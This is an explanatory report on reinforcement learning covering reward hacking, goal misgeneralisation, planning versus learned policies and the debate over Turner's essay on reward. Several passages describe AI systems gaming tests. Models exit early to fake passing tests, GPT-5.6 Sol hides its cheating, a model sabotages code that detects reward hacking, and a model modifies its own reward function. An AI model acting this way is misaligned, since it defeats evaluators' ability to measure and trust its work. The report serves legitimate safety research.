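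More recent robots use the same approach for less repetitive tasks. In *Learning Coordinated Badminton Skills for Legged Manipulators* (2025), Yuntao Ma and three colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a single policy to control the legs and arm of a four-legged robot that plays badminton against people. They too measured the real camera's errors and added them to the simulator. The robot learned to tilt its body to keep the shuttlecock in view, because better tracking led to more hits. It managed rallies of up to ten shots, which is far from champion level, but it has to respond to a different shot each time, while Swift always flew the same track.

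### Hide-and-seek

In self-play, other learning agents create new situations for the policy, so training can produce strategies that its designers never described. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), where two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for it.

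The teams trained with PPO against current and earlier versions of each other, and their tactics changed in this order:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders pushed boxes together to block doorways or build a shelter, and locked them.
3. The seekers pushed a ramp against the shelter and climbed over the wall.
4. The hiders locked the ramps out of reach before building the shelter.
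5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then moved the box to the shelter while standing on it.
6. The hiders locked every box and ramp before hiding.

With the default settings, it took about 132 million episodes to reach the fourth of these stages. The reward stayed the same throughout while each team's opponents changed. Once most hiders were inside shelters, chasing no longer brought the seekers any reward, and the rare episodes in which a seeker happened to go up a ramp had much higher returns than the others. Training made those actions more common, which lowered the hiders' returns until some of them happened to move the ramps away.

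The designers had supplied boxes, ramps and locks, so the agents discovered uses for tools but did not invent the tools. Agents could ride on boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they were not standing on the floor. The designers found this surprising and interesting, but they would have called it a bug if they had wanted a realistic simulation of pushing boxes.

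### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the defined reward in a way the designer did not want. The best-known case is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described for OpenAI in 2016. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course and not for finishing. The trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without ever finishing the race.

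Evolution produces similar results. Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues collected cases from their own field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed because he wanted them to evolve ways of moving. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high speed for the length of the test.

In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The copying rate rose anyway, because some programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test inputs, so the test never caught them. Making the test inputs resemble those of the main environment helped but did not stop the rise. Programs then evolved to perform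 the tasks that sped up their copying only at random times, so some passed the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along whole lines of descent. The collection consists of anecdotes that researchers found memorable, so it shows how varied reward hacking can be but not how common it is.

### A formal definition

The intended reward in such cases is usually only an idea in the designer's head. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it down as a second reward function. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the reward used in training (the proxy) and $J_2$ the expected return under the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

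$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In that case, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Leaving out the kitchen then changes the comparison between two sets by at most one room, which is never enough to reverse the owner's ranking.

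This safety disappears when policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen. Their expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.4 under the proxy, but 0.5 and 1.4 under the owner's reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. This result matters for policy gradient methods because softmax policies are always random.

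The definition is strict, since a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. Almost no imperfect reward is completely safe by this standard, but that doesn't mean most imperfect rewards lead to bad behaviour. As evidence of what happens in practice, Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately constructed flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true return rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed.

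A small error in the reward can cause a large loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an environment with three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a middle state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state. Suppose $M = 20$ and it takes 100 steps on average to get from the waiting state to the middle one. An agent that always heads for the goal earns 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step.

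Now suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of +1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Moving on then earns 0.21 per step, but staying in the middle state forever earns 1. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues show that rewards learned from people's choices can contain this error, because people often prefer a situation for what it will lead to. The effect depends on a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a middle state where it can remain, so a mistaken bonus would do less harm in many other environments.

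### Reward hacking in current language models

When RLVR trains a language model to program, the model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied the consequences. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on such tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the program early with an exit code that the test software read as success.

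At about the same point in training, the model also began to misbehave in ways that the reward had never favoured. It sometimes sabotaged code for detecting reward hacking when the researchers asked it to work on that code. This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although the model still cheated. The added documents made cheating easier for the model to discover, so the study shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

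Cheating has also made it harder to measure what models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of over 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR uses the results to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

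METR detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, obtained solutions it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. R&D World reports METR's three estimates, which depend on how it scored these attempts.

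| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Leaving out the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The usual rule may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had been unable to cheat.

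The test shows that the model cheats, but METR did not trace the cheating to any particular part of OpenAI's training. Training that rewards passing tests would strengthen this kind of behaviour. The training method can also matter. Some GRPO runs that rewarded short answers produced strings of nonsense symbols, while the ES runs did not.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A policy can also go wrong when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in new conditions in which the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise something other than the intended reward. The agent then scores low on the defined reward because of the range of situations it trained on, whereas a reward-hacking agent scores high on a defined reward that is itself faulty.

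Langosco and colleagues' main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained a reactive policy with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

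The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident. To estimate how often such accidents happened, the researchers measured how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. It touched the real coin only slightly more often. A replication in *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for an agent that ignored it.

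The policy had also not quite learned to "reach the end". When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, in contrast, predicted the highest return just before the wall, where the coin had been during training, and its prediction hardly changed when the coin was absent. The two networks had trained on the same rewards and shared most of their layers, but had learned different substitutes for the coin.

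Running right and seeking the coin earn the same return on every training level, so the reward cannot separate them. The equation for mixtures of policies shows how training can still end up strongly favouring one. Suppose the agent starts by running right in 20% of episodes, seeking the coin in 10% and wandering in 70%, with returns of 1, 1 and 0. The average return is 0.3, so the logits of the three policies change at the rates

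$$0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07, \qquad 0.7 \times (-0.3) = -0.21$$

Training reinforces running right twice as fast because the agent does it twice as often. By the time the average return reaches 0.999, the agent runs right in 97.6% of episodes and seeks the coin in 2.3%. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that such a gap between equally good policies always widens. A behaviour that a network learns easily can therefore displace the intended one without ever earning a higher return.

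They also produced the effect in a language model with a billion parameters. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, chosen at random. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered its accuracy on B from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Accuracy on B fell because training had selected Alice, who refused those questions, and not because the model had lost the answers. The researchers built this failure in on purpose, so it demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show that ordinary models contain such characters.

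### Which goal the agent learns

When several features identify the goal during training, a test that separates them shows which one the policy uses. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents had one goal, and others were given a second goal in a later stage of training. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the earlier result, so the preferred feature seems to depend on the details of the images and the network.

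The choices were nonetheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. In about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even when the later goal had none of the same features. If both goals were red, the agent learned less about the new shape, because following the colour already earned much of the reward. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences. Language models also go through several stages of training, but they are very different from these small networks, and Brown and Young did not test whether the same pattern holds for them.

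### Attempts at a remedy

More varied training is the most direct remedy. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent reached it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The behaviour was harder to correct in mazes, where an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

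*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few corrective levels may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible return may never correct it. In the paper's experiments with ordinary random levels, correcting the policy required about 10% of levels to separate the true goal from the substitute in two environments, and about 1% in a third.

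Their remedy is to train on the levels where the policy does worst compared with what is possible. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$ is

$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. A policy that runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that looks for high regret will therefore choose the rare levels again and again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy which comes within $\varepsilon$ of minimising its worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under any mix of the available levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, a tenth of what ordinary training needed.

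The program has to estimate the best possible return, and one method uses the highest return so far. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the agent rarely did well on the levels that mattered, so the estimated regret on those levels was small, and one regret-based method did worse than training on random levels. The approach also assumes that the designer can generate levels that separate the two goals, and that the reward is correct in them.

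When no such levels are available before deployment, the agent needs another source of information. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* received no rewards on the test levels, where the coin was not at the end of the level, but it continued to learn there. The paper reports that it generalised to the coin.

Researchers can also look for a wrong goal in the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, whose rules a person can read. In one test, the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task, but the researchers could see from its rules, without changing the environment, that it had not learned to reach the goal in general. A neural network has no readable rules, so finding out what a maze-solving network responds to takes experiments on its internal values.

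## How a trained policy differs from a system that represents its goal

When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent still ran to the right. A program that stored the goal "reach the coin" and the coin's position, and could plan a route, would have gone to the coin. The two systems can behave identically throughout training because they differ in what each contains when it chooses an action.

### A planner and a policy on five squares

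A planner combines a stored goal, a model and a search. The goal can be a single entry, such as a position to reach, or a *utility function* $U$ that gives every possible outcome a number. The model $f$ predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions from the current state $s$. The search compares the predicted outcomes and picks the best sequence:

$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_n^*) = \arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} U\big(f(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)\big)$$

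For example, an agent might start in the middle of a line of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with the goal at the right end. The planner's goal entry is 5. Its model is a rule that "right" adds one to the square number and "left" subtracts one, except at the ends. Its search simulates all 30 sequences of one to four moves and picks the shortest one that ends on the goal square, which is to move right twice.

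A reactive policy for the same task observes the number of the current square and has one parameter per square, the gap between the logits of "right" and "left". It trains by policy gradient in episodes of at most ten steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the right end. Suppose training has raised the gap to 5 in the second, third and fourth squares, so the agent chooses "right" there with probability 0.993. In the fifth square the gap is still 0, because every episode that reached it ended there.

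When the goal moves to the left end, changing the planner's entry from 5 to 1 makes it go left at its next decision, without any new experience. The policy has no such entry, so the agent still goes right, reaches the end of the line and shuttles between the last two squares. The agent would take about 9.9 million steps on average to reach the left end by chance.

Retraining starts slowly because the trained agent receives no reward until it moves left twice in a row from the middle, which happens in about one of every 22,000 episodes. An untrained agent that picks left or right with equal probability makes those two moves in one of every four episodes.

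A programmer could reverse this policy by changing the signs of three parameters, but that amounts to writing a new policy by hand. It works only because each parameter's effect is obvious. In a network with thousands of parameters, a programmer usually can't tell which ones to change.

The planner is flexible only about the things it stores separately. If the two moves swapped their effects and nobody corrected the model, the planner would choose "left, left" and travel right.

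### Rats and devalued food

Psychologists devised a test of this kind for animals long before anyone applied it to neural networks. A rat might press a lever because it expects food and wants it. Or past rewards might have strengthened its response to the lever, as Edward Thorndike proposed, without the rat learning that pressing brings food. Both accounts predict the same behaviour until the food loses its value.

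Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food earned by pressing, and a control group an aversion to the other food. In the test, pressing the lever delivered no food, so the rats could not learn then that pressing now produced something unpleasant. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Illness alone cannot explain the result, because the control group had acquired an equally strong aversion.

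These rats behaved like the planner after its goal entry changed, but later experiments found the opposite after longer training. Drummond and Niv's *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* describes a typical design in which rats with about 4 daily training sessions press much less after devaluation, while rats with about 15 keep pressing for food they no longer want.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained both results with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based system stores the task as a tree: pressing the lever delivers food, entering the food tray obtains it, and the food is worth 1. After devaluation, the food's value falls to 0, and the system recalculates that pressing is worth 0 too. A model-free system stores only a total value for each action, so pressing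 still has a *cached* value of 1. As Drummond and Niv point out, the system cannot subtract the food's contribution from that total because it never stored that contribution separately.

According to Daw and colleagues, the brain uses whichever system gives the more certain estimate of an action's value. The model-based system makes better use of limited experience, but each step of its search adds error, which the model-free system avoids by looking up a stored value. In their simulations, the model-free system took over lever pressing after long training, while the model-based system kept control of entering the tray, which is one step closer to the food.

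Rats show a similar pattern, though the evidence from tray entries after long training is limited. Evidence from brain damage supports the idea of two systems more strongly. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, and rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex are insensitive even after moderate training. The simulations matched the general pattern of the results but did not fit the data precisely.

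A policy network has no separate record of the outcome either, so it would fail the devaluation test in the same way as the model-free system.

### Policies that receive the goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned policy*, written $\pi(a \mid o, g; \theta)$, receives a description of the goal $g$ along with the observation. On the line of five squares, training would use a different goal in each episode and give a reward for reaching that goal. The table of parameters then needs an entry for each pair of current square and goal square, or 20 entries if we leave out pairs where the agent is already at the goal. When the goal changes from 5 to 1, the agent turns left at once. It behaves like the planner, but it has no model and doesn't compare outcomes.

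| What changes | Ordinary policy | Goal-conditioned policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal moves, but nobody updates the system | Goes to the old goal | Goes to the old goal | Goes to the old goal |
| The goal moves, and someone enters its new position | Has no place to enter it | Goes to the new goal, if training covered it | Goes to the new goal |
| "Left" and "right" swap effects, and someone enters the new rule | Has no place to enter it | Has no place to enter it | Goes to the goal |

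Training on many goals takes more data, since most episodes show how to reach only one of them. *Hindsight experience replay*, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, reuses failed episodes. If the agent aimed for square 5 and ended in square 2, the program also stores the episode as a successful attempt to reach square 2. The technique suits methods that can learn from past episodes.

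How well the policy handles new goals depends on the network. A table has no useful entry for a goal that never came up in training, but a network that had learned to compare the two square numbers could also handle a longer line. Even then, the policy can accept only a square number as its goal, while a planner can use any utility function over the outcomes its model predicts, such as "reach the left end but stay off square 2".

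The policy of Swift, the racing drone, received the position of the next gate, which is a limited form of goal input. A language model's goal input is much broader, because the user's instruction is part of the text it reads and training covers a huge variety of instructions. It is therefore weak evidence of planning if the model behaves differently when the instruction changes. The same caution applies to the rats, since an animal whose responses depended directly on disgust could pass a devaluation test without planning.

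### Calculating an answer or learning to produce it

Beren Millidge describes the difference in terms of when the optimisation happens. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), he calls a system a *direct optimiser* if it works out the best answer to each new situation on the spot. An *amortised optimiser* learns a function from situations to answers in advance. To amortise a cost is to spread it over many uses, and here the cost is that of training. If $a^*_i$ is a good action in situation $s_i$ and $L$ measures how far the function's answer is from it, the two approaches are

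$$\text{direct:}\quad a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

$$\text{amortised:}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a^*_i\big), \qquad a = f_{\phi^*}(s)$$

A direct optimiser searches over actions every time it acts, whereas an amortised one searches over the parameters $\phi$ during training and afterwards only evaluates $f_{\phi^*}$.

Reinforcement learning usually has no examples of good actions to copy, so policy gradient methods learn from sampled returns. Millidge still classes the resulting policies as amortised optimisers and planners as direct optimisers.

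The computation needed for direct search grows quickly with the number of moves considered. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 sequences of four moves and more than 600 billion of eight. A policy network needs only one pass through its layers to choose a move, however far ahead the consequences lie. Search is also difficult when outcomes are random, the agent sees only part of the state, or actions are continuous. But a planner with an accurate model can improve its answer to a problem by searching for longer, and it can solve problems unlike any it has seen.

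The accuracy of an amortised optimiser depends on its training data and on how well the network generalises. It can be inaccurate even in familiar situations, because the same parameters serve all of them and the answer to any one may be a compromise. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piche and colleagues, 2021) replaced the usual single mapping with a learned procedure that refines its answer over several steps before acting. This improved performance on standard continuous-control tasks, which suggests that the single mapping had been missing some achievable return.

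Many strong systems combine the two approaches. A learned policy suggests promising actions, a learned value function estimates how good the resulting positions are, and a search uses both. Researchers can measure what the search contributes by switching it off and leaving the network unchanged.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play, using only the rules. For each position, its network returns a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues combine the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by repeated simulation.

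1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest sum of average value so far and an exploration bonus. The bonus is proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it evaluates that position once with the network.
3. It uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path.
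4. After many simulations, it chooses a move according to the visit counts.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and another 0.2. After three visits to the first move, its bonus is proportional to 0.1, while the bonus for the unvisited second move is still proportional to 0.2. The search then tries the second move unless the first has a clearly higher average value, which can reveal that the move the network rated more probable is a mistake.

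During training, the network learned to reproduce the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner of each game. Its move probabilities therefore approximate the search's result without running it. Each improvement in the network made the next round of searches stronger. This is not a policy gradient method, because the network learns by copying the search's choices.

Silver and colleagues then let the final network play alone, always choosing its most probable move. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

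| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |

A policy network that evaluated each position once, without search, was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional player using search on 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised the network's Elo rating by 2,130 points. If the Elo formula held over so large a gap, the network alone would win fewer than one in 100,000 games against itself with search.

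AlphaGo Zero is less flexible than the planner on five squares. Its search uses the rules of Go as an explicit model, but it also relies on a network that learned to predict who wins under those rules. If the definition of winning changed, the program could score finished games correctly straight away, but the network's estimates for unfinished games would still reflect the old definition.

### Chess without search

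Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search algorithm's skill a network could learn. They took 10 million human games and used the chess program Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

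Memorisation cannot explain the results, because new games soon reach positions that were not in the training data. In online blitz, the largest network reached an Elo rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people often resign in lost positions where programs play on, the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may take more advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

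They also ran a tournament in which most players faced the same opponents. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open project based on AlphaZero's methods. Ratings in this table are not comparable with the Go ratings.

| System | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (policy network), 1,992 (value network) | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 (policy network), 2,418 (value network) | 2,858 |
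| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | none |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move (the source of the training data) | none | 2,711 |

Search raised the ratings of the AlphaZero and Leela networks by 440 to 693 points, depending on which network was used without search as the baseline. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates was still rated 412 points below Stockfish. It fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Larger networks and more data narrowed the gap, but Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether even larger networks would close it.

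The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's estimated chance of winning is 100% for any forced checkmate, so a checkmate in three moves and one in five received the same training label. In one game the program chose the slower checkmate. On the next move it could start a different one, because it had no record of its earlier choice, and sometimes it lost a winning position. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. A planner with the stored goal "checkmate in as few moves as possible" would not have needed the fix, though labels that distinguished fast checkmates from slow ones might have helped too.

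The network did not save computation as expected. Labelling about 530 million training positions took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. Even if training and running the network took no computation, it would have to play about as many new positions to save that much time. In fact, Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as too slow for practical use. Amortisation saves computation more easily when the search it replaces is less efficient than Stockfish's.

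These networks learned from Stockfish's estimates rather than from reward, so the experiment shows how well a network can play without search, but not what policy-gradient training would produce. "Without search" means only that the program around the network doesn't search. The layers might still carry out something like a search internally, which the next section examines.

### Turner's argument about reward

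A reward-trained policy without an editable goal might still contain a goal of some kind. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the common assumption that this goal would be reward itself. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward, because the definition concerns its choices.

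In Turner's account, reward acts on a policy as a multiplier in the update. It strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, even if they did not involve reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself, because training has not strengthened any tendency to seek the button.

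Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as much as obtaining reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not generally try to maximise the number of their descendants. This comparison shows that selecting for an outcome doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it, but it doesn't show how often selection fails to produce one.

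Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest return, but Turner argues that they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. A real agent cannot try every action in every situation. An agent that already pursued some other goal might also avoid seizing the button, because the resulting updates could change that goal.

Turner expected that capable agents might value reward to some degree, though not primarily, and he allowed that some training algorithms might produce true reward optimisers. A note he added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

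The simplest cases in this report support him. The policy on five squares receives no reward as input and has nothing that could represent it. The CoinRun policy learned to go right, not to seek the coin or reward. But these are small networks, and much of the disagreement is about systems that can understand how they are trained.

### Replies to Turner

Some critics argue that *Reward is not the optimization target* covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. They say that people often plan, and that any highly capable AI system will too, because planning is so useful. If a planner ranks actions by the total reward it predicts, then reward is its goal by construction. Millidge agrees that reward is the target of direct optimisers and that Turner's description fits amortised ones. In the comments on the essay, Jacob Cannell objected to an example in which an agent avoids a large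 reward because it foresees how the resulting update would change it. He argued that an agent able to predict its future updates could also predict its future reward, and would choose the larger reward.

This reply defeats any attempt to extend Turner's argument to agents that explicitly maximise predicted reward. But planning alone does not make reward an agent's goal. The planner on five squares plans towards a square, and changing the reward in its environment would not affect its choices unless someone also changed its goal entry.

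The term "model-free" describes the training algorithm, so a network trained with PPO or GRPO may still contain a model of its environment, especially after pretraining. Language models trained with these algorithms therefore fall within the stated scope of Turner's essay, but he wrote at the time that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in the same comments. An agent that understands the world well can choose the actions it expects to lead to reward. It will tend to score higher than an agent that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Lukas Finnveden added that even a slight difference between the two strategies is enough if it is consistent. If people give the rewards, for example, an agent can almost always do a little better by working out what will impress them.

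Steven Byrnes replied that an agent might acquire the goal of completing tasks early on, while reward and task completion still coincide. If it then understood its own training, it could avoid the experiences that would teach it to prefer reward. Christiano thought this implausible unless the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

The equation for mixtures of policies from the previous section shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose one policy always completes the task and another always does what earns reward. They behave identically in 99% of training episodes. In the other 1%, the reward is faulty, and only the reward-seeking policy gets it. The returns are then 0.99 and 1, and if $w$ is the probability of following the reward-seeking policy, the gap between the two logits changes at the rate

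$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\eta_{\text{reward}} - \eta_{\text{task}}\right) = 2w(1-w) \times 0.01$$

| Initial probability of seeking reward | Time until it reaches one half |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 5,400 |
| 0.1% | about 51,000 |
| 0.0001% | about 50 million |

With a step size of 1, a unit of time corresponds to roughly one update. Christiano's conclusion holds in every row if training lasts long enough. Turner's holds if training ends before then, or if reward and task never diverge, which makes the rate zero. The equation is idealised, so the numbers show only how strongly the outcome can depend on the starting point.

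The calculation also leaves out a third policy, one that completes the task and has learned a specific trick for each faulty reward. This policy earns the same return of 1 without any general tendency to seek reward. A general tendency would have the advantage when the faults vary so much that tricks learned on one task don't work on the next. In the essay, Turner similarly concedes that training on a broad range of tasks may strengthen reward-seeking because seeking reward helps in all of them.

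### Does reward hacking settle the question?

Language models now often exploit faulty tests, and some critics take this as proof that the models optimise reward. Turner answered in December 2025 that "reward hacking" covers two things. In *specification gaming*, the model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring answer, for example by writing the expected test results into its code. In *reward optimisation*, the model pursues the score for its own sake and would, for example, alter the program that calculates it. Turner holds that almost all observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay did not address.

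The distinction is sound, because an update that strengthens whatever earned a reward will strengthen successful cheating even if the model has no desire for reward. But a model that sought reward would also cheat on faulty tests, so the cases of cheating described earlier fit either explanation.

Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious forms of specification gaming and then gave it the chance to modify its own reward function. By his count, the model modified it in 8 of about 33,000 trials. The low rate is evidence against a strong general drive for reward in that model. It is weaker evidence about more capable models trained for longer, and a model might refrain for other reasons, such as earlier training against tampering.

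In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking was unlikely to become an agent's main goal because the agent would learn other goals before it had any concept of reward. But a language model has already learned that concept from text about AI when reinforcement learning begins. In terms of the table above, pretraining may raise the initial probability of seeking reward. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it without deliberate encouragement.

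He has also said he would be proved wrong if a model trained with standard reinforcement learning chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and tried to influence the signal itself. A model's written reasoning would not be enough, because a phrase such as "to get a higher reward" could reflect a real goal, a step towards another goal, or a habit of wording picked up from text about AI.

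Researchers could also adapt the devaluation experiments to a model that has learned to game its tests. They would tell the model that test results no longer affect its reward, then measure whether it still games them. If it did, it would resemble the rats that kept pressing the lever after long training. If it stopped, it might have been pursuing reward, or it might only have learned to adapt to statements about scoring, as a goal-conditioned policy adapts to its goal input. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to vary how the model learns about the change, including in ways that never came up in training.

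## Planning found inside trained policies

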